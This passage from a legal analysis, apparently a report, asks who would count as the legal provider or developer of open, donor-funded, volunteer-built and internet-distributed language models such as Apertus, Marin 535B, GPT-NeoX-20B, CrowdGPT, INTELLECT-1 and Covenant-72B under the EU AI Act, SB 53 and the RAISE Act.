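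The European Open Source AI Index's *Apertus* describes the institute as a non-profit research institute, but this does not establish that it is a legal person. If it is one, it has a good claim to be the provider, because it accepted the role in an official document. If it is only a name for joint work by the two universities, the Commission would probably treat the universities as the providers. Naming a provider on the form is useful evidence, but the Commission does not have to accept it.

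The uncertainty has little practical effect because ETH Zurich and EPFL are permanent public institutions that employ the people who led the project and can find the training records. If the Commission sent a request to the wrong one, the other could answer it.

The makers would also struggle to argue that they supply Apertus outside any commercial activity. They plan regular releases for industry and public administration as well as for researchers. The canton of Ticino already uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents, and the news outlet Bajour uses it to prepare a daily newsletter. These plans and uses look much more like regular supply than BigScience's single release does.

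The identity of the provider would matter more if a future version passed the systemic-risk threshold. Apertus 1.5 may already be close. Its summary gives no compute figure, but lists 17 trillion tokens of text. If this is all the text used to train the larger model, including any used for the first version, the formula gives about 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP before counting images and audio. If the team instead trained the finished 2025 model on another 17 trillion tokens, the total would be about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

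The first reading is more likely, since the template calls for the overall size of the training data. Under the second reading, the Commission would presume systemic risk, and someone would have to take responsibility for the heavier duties, so a shared email address would not be enough.

### OpenEuroLLM and the grant coordinator

OpenEuroLLM is closer to the consortium the Commission had in mind. The project started in February 2025 with EU funding and has about 20 partners, including universities, companies and supercomputing centres. Charles University in Prague coordinates it.

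A grant coordinator is not automatically the provider. Under the EU's standard grant agreement, the coordinator submits reports, distributes payments and handles communication with the funding body, while all partners are responsible for carrying out the project. Each partner normally owns the results it produces, and partners own a result jointly if they cannot separate their contributions. A university could therefore coordinate the grant without designing the model, holding the weights or owning the result.

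If a company in such a consortium directs the training and publishes the weights under its own name, it would be the provider because it meets both parts of the definition, even if the university handles the reports and payments. If the consortium instead released the model under the project's name, the university would be the first candidate, because the Commission's guidance refers to the coordinator and the university already represents the group. The university could still try to show that another partner made the important decisions.

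Hugging Face was in a similar position when it applied for time on Jean Zay. The application is good evidence that the company had a leading role in BigScience, but not proof that it directed BLOOM's development.

### What would make the provider easier to identify

The most important factor is whether at least one responsible institution still exists when the duties apply. The Commission can write to ETH Zurich or EPFL even if the Swiss National AI Institute turns out to have no legal personality. BLOOM's release names its developer more clearly than Apertus's does, but the body that used that name no longer exists.

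A written agreement can make up for some of this if the partners sign it before training starts. OpenEuroLLM's grant agreement identifies the partners and their coordinator, whereas BigScience's licence refers only to "participants". Partners can also agree who will keep the data records, who will hold the weights and who will answer the Commission after the funding ends. They can give one partner the role that the law describes for a provider, although a contract alone cannot make that partner the provider.

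The name on the release is part of the legal definition of a developer, and it is the simplest thing to get right. A consortium that wants it to be predictable who counts as the developer should have a permanent institution publish the weights under its own name and use the project's name only for the model.

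## Marin 535B: an open project trained on donated computing power

The non-profit Open Athena trained the language model Marin 535B-A23B between August and November 2026 on processors that a charitable foundation paid for. Like Apertus, the model has a lasting institution behind it, but its computing power came from an outside donor. This raises the question of whether a donor of computing power can become the model's legal developer.

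### The run and its size

According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for any one token, and its training data totals 18 trillion tokens. Open Athena expected pretraining to end on 1 December, but Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, reported that it finished on 5 November. Open Athena does not appear to have released the finished weights by early December. Post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems, was still to come.

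The usual formula, with only the active parameters, gives the pretraining compute:

C ≈ 6 × (2.3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The August plan was slightly higher, at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 18.75 trillion tokens, according to *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 虎嗅网. Either way, the model's training compute is about 25 times the EU's general-purpose threshold and about a quarter of the systemic-risk threshold. It is also about a fortieth of the 10²⁶ operations in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so neither state law applies to the model. Post-training also counts toward the total, but Open Athena would have to use three times as much compute on it as on pretraining to reach the systemic-risk threshold.

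Marin 535B could reach the EU market before anyone announces its release. The Marin project shares checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved partway through training. A checkpoint that anyone can download might count as the first supply of the model. Open Athena could argue that an unfinished checkpoint is still research, but this defence is weak if companies can build on the checkpoint.

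### Who decides what Marin trains?

David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford University in 2024. In *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), Hall credits Larry Dial with leading the work on the architecture and training recipe, and Will Held with finding most of the source data and running the experiments that determined the data mixture. The team started from 152 open datasets and ran just over 1,000 small training experiments to decide how much of each kind of text to use (Held, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, 2026). About ten people work on Marin full-time, and Open Athena employs all the full-time engineers.

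Anyone may propose an experiment. Under Marin's guidelines, the proposer describes the change and predicts its effect in a public issue on the code-sharing site GitHub. Someone then writes the code, tests it at very small scale and estimates the cost of the full experiment. The full experiment runs only if reviewers approve it after looking at the code and the test result. Marin's maintainers warn contributors that they are unlikely to accept speculative changes and that they refuse code an AI agent produced in one attempt.

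An outsider can therefore influence the model without controlling it. Marin's Hugging Face page invites anyone who shares the project's aims to contribute, but the expensive machines run only what the reviewers approve. Outside influence has also been small so far. In October 2026 the team released Snowball, a smaller model with 67 billion parameters. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that this was the first time researchers from outside Open Athena and Stanford had made substantial contributions to Marin. Two were from the University of California, Berkeley, and one from the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. They worked on post-training, after the team had settled the design and most of the data.

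Stanford's role is harder to define. In *Marin*, a talk at a machine learning conference, Liang (2026) appeared as a Stanford professor and Marin's creator, and 虎嗅网 still described the 535B run as Stanford's. But Marin moved to Open Athena in mid-2025, after Open Athena's chief executive, Jeff Hammerbacher, offered it the money and staff to become a proper laboratory. Although Stanford researchers may still contribute, the university does not employ the full-time engineers and did not receive the donated computing power.

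The names on Marin's releases have changed along with the project's host organisation. The model card for the first model, reproduced on NVIDIA's *marin-8b-instruct* page, lists the developer as "The Marin team at Stanford CRFM", a Stanford research centre. The card for the next model, Marin 32B, lists "The Marin community team" and a Stanford email address. Snowball is in Open Athena's Hugging Face account.

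Marin 32B is the hardest of the three cases to fit into the AI Act. Training it took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well above the threshold for general-purpose models, and it was released after the provider duties began in August 2025. The Marin project had just moved to Open Athena, but the model card lists Stanford as the contact and a loosely defined community as the developer. The Commission could argue that Open Athena, Stanford or the community is the provider.

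Snowball used about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, just above the threshold, and Open Athena is the natural candidate for its provider. Open Athena will also be the natural candidate for the 535B model if it publishes that model in the same way. It releases models regularly, and Marin published both earlier models under Apache 2.0, which lets businesses use them. These facts weaken any argument that Open Athena has no commercial activity because it gives models away for science. If the new model has the same licence and meets the other open-source conditions, its provider would need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

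Someone who trains the open weights further without acting for Open Athena could become the provider of a modified version. Under the Commission's one-third rule, this would take about 6 trillion more training tokens if the number of active parameters stays the same, far more than most university groups could afford.

### The Huang Foundation's gift

The donor was the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, the charity of Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang and his wife, Lori. The Manila Times' *Nvidia CEO's foundation buys $108 million of AI computing from CoreWeave* (2026) reported in May that the foundation was buying computing time from CoreWeave, a cloud company, and donating it to universities and other non-profit institutes. The value so far was $108.3 million, according to a filing. CoreWeave supplied Marin with 768 of Nvidia's GB200 processors from 15 July, and Marin's engineers decided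 what to run on them.

The foundation is not the provider under the AI Act. It did not design or train the model, and there is no sign that it had the model developed for itself. In Open Athena's announcement, Huang described the gift as a way to give researchers everywhere access to large models, which is how a supporter would describe it, not a customer. The announcement's title includes the foundation's name, but this thanks the foundation as a donor and does not mean the model was released under its name.

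If Open Athena repeated the run at fifty times the scale, with 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations, the foundation, like any donor that only pays for processors, would still not be a frontier developer under California law.

Under New York's broader definition of "person", the Attorney General could claim that the foundation and Open Athena were "acting in concert", since they had an agreement and a shared aim. The foundation would then be part of the group that trained the model. But the same reasoning would include CoreWeave and almost any other supplier that knew what its customer was doing. A court would more likely limit the group to parties that took part in the training.

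If the court disagreed, the foundation's finances would matter. 凤凰网's *黄仁勋辞任CEO后，夫妻共同管理的92亿美元慈善版图迎来变数？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on tax filings, puts the foundation's paper investment gains in 2024 at about $5 billion. If the group's revenue included the foundation's, and these paper gains counted as revenue, the group would be a large frontier developer. Without the foundation, Open Athena would probably stay below the $500 million line. The Chinese financial site 中财网's *黄仁勋基金会3.5亿算力订单曝光 CoreWeave反弹潜力获关注* (2026) puts the foundation's total commitment to CoreWeave at $350 million. Even if Open Athena received all of it in one year and recorded it as revenue, the gift alone would be below that line.

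The foundation would also struggle to do a developer's work. According to 凤凰网, Lori Huang is its president and Jensen Huang its secretary and chief financial officer, and each reports working one hour a week for it. The foundation has not published a staff list. It had net assets of about $9.2 billion at the end of 2024, so it could pay a fine, but it would need information from Open Athena to document a training run.

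Borrelli (2026), in *Lori Huang's Nvidia-funded foundation gained about $2.3 billion in a day*, reports that most of the foundation's payouts go to a donor-advised fund, an account at another charity from which the donor recommends grants. If a gift of computing power came from such a fund, the charity that runs the fund would be the legal donor, and it would know even less about the model than the foundation does.

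### Cloud credits and public grants

Google's TPU Research Cloud, which gives researchers free use of Google's AI chips, supplied the computing power for Marin's earlier 8B and 32B models. Google owned and operated the machines, so it was closer to the training than the Huang Foundation was. It also had some influence on the schedule. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how the team began on "preemptible" chips, which Google could take back at short notice, and moved to older dedicated chips as the preemptible ones became scarce.

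Donating computing power does not make Google the developer. A cloud company that sells processor time is not normally the developer of its customers' models, and charging nothing gives it no more say in the design. Publicizing the model does not make Google the developer either. *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025), a Google blog post co-written by a Google product manager, describes the 8B model as Stanford's project.

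A cloud company that donates computing power may have legal duties if it also hosts the resulting model. Nvidia offers the 8B model on its website, with a notice that Nvidia neither owns nor developed it. Under the AI Act, hosting someone else's model does not make a company its provider. SB 53 is less clear. It requires "a frontier developer" that deploys a new frontier model to publish a transparency report, and large AI companies may already be frontier developers because of their own models. Read literally, this could require such a company to report on a frontier model that somebody else trained with its credits. The Legislature probably meant the requirement to apply only to the model's own developer.

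Public computing centres, such as those behind BLOOM and Apertus, are in a similar position even when they lend engineers as well as machines, and the state laws may not apply to them at all.

| Donor | AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation that buys processor time | Not the provider if it only donates | Not a frontier developer if it only donates | Same, with a small risk of belonging to a group "acting in concert" |
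| Cloud company that gives credits | Not the provider, even if it hosts the weights | Not the model's developer, but hosting could raise a reporting question | Same group risk as a foundation |
| Public centre that grants hours | Not the provider, although a public body can be one | Not a frontier developer, and perhaps not a "person" | Probably not a "person"; Empire AI is exempt |

### What would make a donor the developer?

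Under the AI Act, it would make the biggest difference if the donor had commissioned the model, but only if the donor also published it as its own. If the foundation had asked Open Athena to build a model for biology and Open Athena had published it under its own name, Open Athena would still be the provider.

Naming a model after its donor does not prove that the donor commissioned it either, because a project may choose the name out of gratitude, as universities do with buildings. The Commission could treat the name as evidence, but it would still have to show that the donor had commissioned the model. A donor can avoid the question by accepting thanks in the documentation instead of having the model named after it.

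Under the state laws, the name on the release does not matter. A donor risks being counted as the developer mainly if it both helps to start the training and controls what the processors run. The Huang Foundation paid for the machines, but there is no evidence that it kept control over what they ran.

Most grant conditions, such as open publication or a progress report, do not involve the donor in development. But a deadline can shape a model. Dial writes that Marin's first goal was to use the processors to produce the best possible model by December, and lists the deadline first among the factors that determined the model's size. The team allowed about 25 days to prepare, 80 to train and 15 in reserve. Dial does not say who set the deadline. If the foundation did, it limited what Marin could build but left the engineers to choose within that limit.

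A condition that let the donor approve the training data, replace the architecture or stop the run would be more serious, because the donor would then be doing part of the coordinator's work. Free engineering help can have a similar effect. The Manila Times reported that Nvidia planned to offer it to some of the foundation's recipients, though it is unclear whether Marin was one of them. A company could become one of the model's developers if its engineers choose the design, but engineers who only fix software faults are contributors at most.

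Exclusive rights to the finished model would suggest, under the AI Act, that the donor had commissioned it. They would change nothing under the state laws, for the same reason that buying a university's model does not make a company a frontier developer. An open licence gives the donor only what everyone else gets, so it provides little evidence about the donor's role.

### Does working in public help a regulator?

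A regulator could find answers to many of its questions in Marin's public records without having to ask the team. The team documented the 535B model's architecture, data and expected performance on GitHub, and published its progress while the model was training. The Commission could calculate the compute itself and check whether Marin should have expected to pass the systemic-risk threshold. It could also see who proposed a change and who approved it. Hall lists who led each part of the work, because large author lists often make it unclear who did what.

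The same records could also help a provider write its summary of training content, since Marin's list of datasets and the code that filtered them are public. But Held notes that most of the text came from a handful of other open-source laboratories, so the records show where Marin got the text more clearly than how those laboratories first collected it.

The main weakness of these records is that they identify individuals but not a legal developer. A GitHub account shows who wrote a piece of code, but not whether that person was acting for Open Athena, Stanford or no institution. The upload history of the 8B model has the same problem. An account called "dlwh" added files to Marin's repository, and the same name appears in the Stanford contact address on the 32B card. The account's owner was almost certainly publishing for the project, but that does not show which institution was responsible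 for the project at the time.

Marin's public log shows a small team with one employer deciding what to run. This is strong evidence that Open Athena is the developer, and Open Athena would find it difficult to argue otherwise after publishing the log. Public development could spread responsibility across more people if outsiders made most of the decisions. An organiser could then point to hundreds of people who had each proposed something, and each of them could reply that somebody else had approved it.

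## EleutherAI and CrowdGPT: volunteer collectives with and without a legal body

A regulator looking for Marin's legal developer can start with its engineers' employer. EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord and released several widely used language models before it had any legal form. It became a non-profit institute in early 2023. CrowdGPT, a 2026 project to train a small model on volunteers' home computers, names no legal body.

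### How a chat server released language models

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI's Discord server in July 2020 for people who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes how the group worked before it incorporated. Anyone could join the server, and there was "no formal notion" of membership, so anyone who considered themselves a member was one. Someone with an idea ran early experiments alone, recruited volunteers and then asked to use the group's shared computing power, which came from donors such as Google, the cloud company CoreWeave and the AI company Stability AI. Nobody was paid, and some volunteers drifted away without finishing the work they had taken on.

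GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, came out in 2021. InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021) credits it to a team from EleutherAI. The release post by Aran Komatsuzaki, one of its two authors, describes a much smaller role for the group. Komatsuzaki proposed and planned the project, Ben Wang wrote the code and ran the experiments, and the post thanks EleutherAI, among other helpers, for its "general assistance".

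GPT-NeoX-20B, released in February 2022, was more of a group effort. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) lists 17 authors and what each did. Sid Black was the lead developer and "overall point person", and Stella Biderman was the lead scientist and project manager. CoreWeave provided the processors.

| | GPT-J | GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.5 × 10²² FLOP | About 5.8 × 10²² FLOP |
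| Leaders of the work | Wang and Komatsuzaki | Black and Biderman |
| Listed authors | 2 | 17 |
| EleutherAI's role | "General assistance", according to Komatsuzaki | Developer, according to the model card |
| Main compute donor | Google | CoreWeave |

### GPT-NeoX-20B and the 10²³ line

EleutherAI's *GPT-NeoX-20B*, the model card, gives the exact number of parameters, about 20.6 billion. The model trained for 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or 472 billion tokens in total. The usual formula gives:

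C ≈ 6 × (2.06 × 10¹⁰) × (4.72 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.8 × 10²² FLOP

An estimate based on the hardware is higher. Black and colleagues used 96 processors for 1,830 hours, at about 117 trillion operations per second each, which comes to 7.4 × 10²² FLOP. Even if the true total were 30% higher than this estimate, the largest error the European Commission accepts, it would still be just under 10²³ FLOP.

The team spent the equivalent of another 920 hours on scaling experiments, testing and evaluation. Including those hours would raise the hardware estimate to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, above the threshold, but most of this work probably doesn't count under the Commission's rules.

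The threshold is only indicative, and EleutherAI (2022) announced GPT-NeoX-20B as a "general-purpose" model, so the Commission could still argue that the AI Act covers it. The Commission is less likely to argue this about GPT-J, which is at about a seventh of the threshold. Both models are far below the 10²⁶ operations in the two state laws.

### Who was the developer before 2023?

For GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI itself fits the AI Act's definition best. The model card lists it as the developer, and it released the model under its own name. It also had an email address, shared computers and people in charge, which supports the argument that it was an "other body". But a body normally has some way to tell who belongs to it, and EleutherAI deliberately had none.

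If EleutherAI was not a legal body, its leaders are the natural alternative. When Leahy and Black left to run a new company, Conjecture, Leahy wrote in EleutherAI's second retrospective of "handing full control and responsibility for EleutherAI to my trusted friends". This farewell message is not a legal document, but it suggests that a few people could make decisions for the group. It is weaker evidence about any particular model, since members started and ran their own projects. For GPT-NeoX-20B, Black and Biderman are better candidates than Leahy, whose listed contribution was to the paper's discussion of AI safety.

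The 17 authors as a group are a poor choice for the legal developer. Some of them built the training software, while others only evaluated the finished model or wrote about its wider effects. By academic custom, people can also earn authorship for useful work whether or not they had any control over the model.

Wang and Komatsuzaki have a stronger claim to be GPT-J's developer than EleutherAI does, because they planned the model, wrote the code and announced the result. If they released it under their own names, the provider would probably be the two of them as private individuals. If they released it as EleutherAI's model, the release would name a different party from the people who developed it.

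The uploader is the weakest candidate for legal developer. EleutherAI's *gpt-j-6b* (2021), an upload history on Hugging Face, shows that an account called "kurumuz" added GPT-J's weights on 5 August 2021. The account's owner was not a listed author, and the model was already public by then. The Eye, an archive website that also supported the group, hosted the first downloads of GPT-NeoX-20B, but this did not make it the model's developer.

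CoreWeave did more than most compute donors. CoreWeave (2022) announced the model's release on 2 February, a week before the weights could be downloaded, and promoted access through GooseAI, an online service it offered with a partner. If a European customer used the model through GooseAI during that week, a business was the first to supply the model in the EU. But CoreWeave credited EleutherAI with training the model and did not present it as its own, so CoreWeave would still not be the provider.

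If the GPT-NeoX-20B team had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, Black and Biderman could each have been a frontier developer under California law, provided that directing a training run counts as using its computing power. Under New York law, the team would have been a "group of persons acting in concert" on almost any reading, because its members divided the tasks and published together.

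### What incorporation changed

EleutherAI incorporated because doing advanced research on the side had become unsustainable, according to the retrospective, and not to satisfy a regulator. Most of its contributors had full-time jobs. More than twenty regular contributors moved to full-time research. Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit would run the institute, with a board that included Leahy.

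Incorporation makes the developer of new models much easier to identify. The institute can employ people, sign contracts, hold the weights and pay a fine. If its staff train a model and the institute releases it under its own name, the institute is the provider. Individual researchers also gain some protection, because they are not normally liable for a corporation's debts.

Some uncertainty remains about volunteer-led projects. EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers, and its server "does not strongly differentiate" between them and outside collaborators. If a student at another university starts a project on the server, recruits two of the institute's employees and trains a model on the institute's processors, the institute might be the coordinator or only a compute donor. It could settle this by recording, before training starts, which projects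 it runs and which it only supports.

The legal developer of the older models is harder to identify, because the institute did not exist when volunteers trained GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. Incorporating later does not change who did the work. Keeping the weights online does not make the institute the provider either, since only the first supply counts. On a strict view, the developer of GPT-NeoX-20B is still the Discord group that later became the institute.

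The Commission could reply that the institute is the same body with a new legal form. It has the same name and server, it presents the older models as part of its own history, and Biderman was a leader before and after. US courts sometimes hold a new corporation responsible for its predecessor's obligations when it merely continues the same enterprise. This argument would be fairly strong for GPT-NeoX-20B but weaker for GPT-J, because the group may never have had the role that the institute would inherit.

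In practice the institute is also the only party that could do the work. GPT-NeoX-20B is still popular, with almost 880,000 downloads in one month on Hugging Face, and its model card lists EleutherAI as the contact for questions. Black, the lead developer, has left, but the project manager is still at the institute. BLOOM's makers disbanded, leaving nobody who could do the same work for that model.

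### CrowdGPT

CrowdGPT is closer to one person's hobby project than to an institute. Its software would let people lend their home computers to train a shared model. *Crowd-v1*, the model card for its first model, describes a network of about 658 million parameters with random weights. Volunteers download these weights so that they all start from the same point, and training is supposed to turn the network into a working model.

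The card credits the project to "Vxtzq", and the code is in a GitHub repository under the same name. Whoever owns that account decides which changes enter the official code. The card does not identify a company, an association or a real person, or state who operates the infrastructure that connects the volunteers' machines. Vxtzq plausibly does, but whoever wrote the software is not necessarily the one running it.

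The written terms give contributors no special rights, since the MIT licence lets anyone use, change or sell the files. The card includes a promise of an "open model" but no rule about who owns the trained weights, who may publish them or who decides when training ends.

Before CrowdGPT, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2021) invited volunteers, in *Training Transformers Together*, to train a language model over the internet on desktops, laptops and servers. They also offered a starter kit for people who wanted to host similar runs. Someone who used the kit to train a different model would be that model's coordinator, and Borzunov and colleagues would have had no part in it. The same applies to anyone who copies CrowdGPT's public code.

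Crowd-v1 is too small to fall under any of the three laws, regardless of who developed it. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, training would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 1/2,000 of the EU's indicative threshold of 10²³. To reach that threshold, the volunteers would have to train it on about 25 trillion tokens, more than Apertus or Marin 535B used. The starting file can't yet produce a coherent sentence, so it is not a general-purpose model.

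### The same arrangement at 10²³ FLOP

If CrowdGPT trained a model with 20 billion parameters on 850 billion tokens, it would use about 10²³ FLOP. A thousand home computers could finish in about four months if each sustained 10 trillion operations per second, ignoring communication delays. Most home computers could not hold a model of this size, so the software would have to divide it among them, as Pluralis did. The training compute would be about a thousandth of the state thresholds, so only the AI Act could apply.

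If Vxtzq ran the server and published the result as CrowdGPT's model, Vxtzq would be the likely provider. The Act covers private individuals, and a pseudonym should satisfy the condition about the provider's name, because otherwise anyone could avoid the Act by using one. Vxtzq's best defence would be that a hobbyist's single free release is not a commercial activity. If that defence failed, the Commission would still have to identify Vxtzq.

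The duties would be light, because an MIT-licensed model can qualify for the open-source exemptions. The provider would still have to provide a summary of the training content. The server's operator could write it if the server selected the text, but nobody could write it if volunteers were free to train on their own data.

The answer would change if the operator disappeared halfway through training and the volunteers continued without one. No individual would then have both directed the training and released the model. The Commission would have to treat the remaining volunteers as a body, even though they might share nothing but the software on their computers.

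### What a volunteer risks

A volunteer who runs a client helps to train the model, but that alone doesn't make them a provider under the AI Act. California's test is even harder to meet. A home computer sustaining 10 trillion operations per second performs about 3 × 10²⁰ in a year, so it would need more than 300,000 years to reach 10²⁶ by itself. New York's group definition leaves volunteers a small risk if the whole run reaches 10²⁶ operations, but a volunteer who never speaks to the others is hard to describe as acting in concert with them.

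Cleaning data is even further from developing a model. EleutherAI's volunteers assembled the Pile, a dataset of more than 800 gigabytes from 22 sources, which other developers also used. Black and colleagues report that the makers of Jurassic-1, a commercial model, privately confirmed training on it. If preparing data made someone a developer, the Pile's volunteers would count as developers of Jurassic-1, which they had no part in building.

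Code can affect the model more directly. A mistake in the GPT-NeoX-20B software gave each layer two separate normalisation steps instead of a shared one, and the team noticed too late to restart. Whoever wrote that code changed the model's design by accident, which is different from directing its development. Permission to merge code matters more than writing it, especially if the merged file sets the model's size or training data. A volunteer who approves those settings and can start the training run is doing a coordinator's job, even without the title.

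A volunteer's risk rises most when they publish the model. CrowdGPT's clients begin with a complete copy of the weights, whereas a Pluralis contributor held only one piece. If CrowdGPT's clients also received complete copies of the trained model, any of them could upload it first, and anyone who released it under their own name would give the Commission an argument it would not otherwise have. Whether members can also be liable for what a group does is a separate question, which US courts have considered in cases about leaderless networks.

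### Would legal duties end volunteer projects?

Supporters of open development can argue that duties written for companies would end groups like the early EleutherAI. Phang and colleagues found it difficult to keep volunteers committed even when the volunteers had chosen the work. Few, they can say, would stay to write compliance documents, and even fewer would risk a fine. The public would also lose useful research, because outside researchers used EleutherAI's models to study how language models memorise text and store facts. Biderman told the US Senate in a statement that more funding and opportunities for researchers outside the large companies were essential.

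The reply is that a model's risk does not depend on how its makers are organised. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, it can do so whether a company or a chat group trained it. Developers also cannot withdraw a model once they have released its weights. Black and colleagues partly accept this. They justified their release on the grounds that the most aggressive developers already had stronger models, but warned that this argument "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release". A collective that trained one of the world's most capable models could not make the same argument.

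The reply is right about risk, but it does not show that every volunteer should have duties. Making someone responsible for a model because they lent a graphics card would discourage help without making anyone safer. Most volunteer projects fall below the existing thresholds, and the open-source exemptions reduce the duties of those just above the EU's lower threshold. The two positions conflict only over volunteer models with systemic risk, because somebody has to test those models and report incidents. It seems reasonable to expect a project of that size to have a responsible organisation before it starts.

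Creating a legal body takes money and time, and EleutherAI already had known leaders, donors and several successful models when it did so. A newer group could instead ask an existing non-profit to host the project, as Marin did when it moved to Open Athena. To count as the developer, the host would need to actually control the training run, the weights and the release. If it only lent its name and bank account, the volunteers who made the decisions would still more plausibly be the developers, at least under the state laws.

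## INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B: training over the open internet

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B are language models that many machine owners trained together over the internet. The start-up Prime Intellect organised INTELLECT-1 in 2024 and accepted only approved participants. Covenant AI opened Covenant-72B to anyone with powerful enough machines, and a cryptocurrency network paid the owners, who could stay anonymous. Regulators would struggle to reach anonymous owners, so enforcing the law depends even more on finding whoever directs the training run.

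### How INTELLECT-1 trained on three continents

Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, describe a model with 10 billion parameters that trained on 1 trillion tokens in 42 days. Up to 14 groups of machines, called nodes, worked at once in North America, Europe and Asia. Each node had eight of Nvidia's H100 processors and held a complete copy of the model. Training repeated the same cycle:

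1. All nodes started from identical weights.
2. Each node trained its own copy on different text for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes.
3. Each node calculated how far every weight had moved.
4. The nodes averaged these changes and used the result to update the shared model, so that all copies were identical again.

For example, if one node raised a weight by 0.03 and another raised it by 0.01, the average change was 0.02. The nodes exchanged these changes once every 100 steps and stored each number in a quarter of the usual space, so they sent 400 times less data than in ordinary training. An exchange typically took under two minutes within the United States and about eight minutes worldwide.

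Nodes could join or leave during the run. A new node copied the current model from another node while the rest paused. The software removed any node that stopped responding for six seconds, but when four of the twelve dropped out at the same time, the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

### Who directed INTELLECT-1?

Prime Intellect is the obvious developer of INTELLECT-1. Its team led the project, built the training software, added new nodes every few days and published the weights in its own Hugging Face account. The 30 contributors supplied machines but did not design the run. Jaghouar and colleagues thank companies such as Hugging Face, along with people they list only by online names, such as "@oldmankotaro" and "realtek". Prime Intellect may know who these people are, but their identities are not public.

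One contributor, Arcee AI, did much more than lend machines. Three of its employees co-wrote the report, and the team used Arcee's tools after pretraining to generate data and merge versions of the model. This makes Arcee a partner in the development, but Prime Intellect would still be the better candidate for provider under the AI Act because it released the model as its own.

Who counts as the developer has little practical importance for INTELLECT-1, because its training compute of about 6 × 10²² FLOP was below the EU's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. For *INTELLECT-2* (2025), more than 800 nodes helped Prime Intellect post-train an existing model over the internet, while the company trained *INTELLECT-3* (2025) centrally, according to Epoch AI.

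### How strangers joined the Covenant run

Covenant AI trained its model through Bittensor, a network that pays people in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, for AI-related work. Bittensor keeps its records on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The network is divided into subnets, each with its own task and rules. Covenant AI used Subnet 3.

Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report, gives the launch date as 12 September 2025 and says that anyone could take part without approval. The owner of a suitable machine went through these steps:

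1. The owner registered on Subnet 3 and received an ID number.
2. The owner opened an online storage account with the company Cloudflare, then posted its location and a key for reading it on the blockchain.
3. The machine downloaded the current model and its assigned share of the training text.
4. It trained its copy for 30 steps within a fixed window of 20 minutes.
5. It compressed the changes in its weights more than 146-fold and uploaded them.
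6. A validator scored the uploads and chose up to 20 for that round.
7. Every participant downloaded the chosen updates, averaged them and applied the result.

The exchange of updates took about 70 seconds, and then the next round began.

Participants didn't have to give their names, but the hardware requirement kept most people out. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 processors or the equivalent. Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit* (2026), an unsigned blog post, estimates that buying them would cost $240,000 to $320,000. Participants could rent them instead, but the typical participant was probably closer to a small data-centre operator than to one of CrowdGPT's volunteers.

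### How the network scored and paid them

When strangers are paid to help train a model, someone could submit random numbers or copy another participant's work. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe Gauntlet, the system Covenant AI used to prevent this. They had first tested it on a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

The validator measures how much an update improves the model's predictions:

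score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

θ stands for the current weights, Δ for the participant's update and D for a sample of text. L is the model's prediction error on that text, and β scales the update down to make the measurement more stable. If an update reduces the error from 2.50 to 2.49, its score is 0.01. An update that increases the error gets a negative score.

The validator also checks whether an update improves the model more on the participant's assigned text than on other text, as it should if the participant did the assigned training instead of copying someone else's update. Quicker checks catch uploads that are late, in the wrong format or based on an outdated copy of the model. Because single scores vary a lot, the validator ranks participants over many rounds.

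Payment depends on these results. In the 2025 version, the system subtracted the lowest participant's score from everyone's, squared the remainders and divided the reward in proportion to the squares. Three participants with final scores of 1, 2 and 3 would have remainders of 0, 1 and 2 and squares of 0, 1 and 4, so they would receive nothing, 20% and 80% of the reward. Squaring encouraged owners to combine their processors into one strong entry instead of registering several weak ones.

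Bittensor can combine the scores of several validators, each of which has deposited tokens. But in 2025 Lidin and colleagues had the validator with the largest deposit publish the list of chosen updates and keep the official copies of the model for newcomers. Whoever ran that validator had real power over the training. Covenant AI describes fixing the validator's crashes during the 72-billion-parameter run, which suggests that the company at least maintained it.

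### Who wrote the rules?

The 2025 paper has six authors. Four worked for Templar AI, which later became Covenant AI, one was a university researcher, and the sixth was Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves of the Opentensor Foundation. Steeves later said he had written the original mechanism himself, according to *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026), an article on the Bittensor community news site TAO Daily. The Covenant-72B paper does not list him as an author.

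Who made the decisions during the run matters more for identifying the model's developer than who first wrote the scoring rules. Covenant AI reports that it changed the reward rules when machines fell out of step, and shortened the training window when participants found ways to work faster. Lidin and colleagues also reduced the effect of each round's update after progress slowed. Covenant AI's team acted as a coordinator in making these decisions.

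### Twenty participants or seventy?

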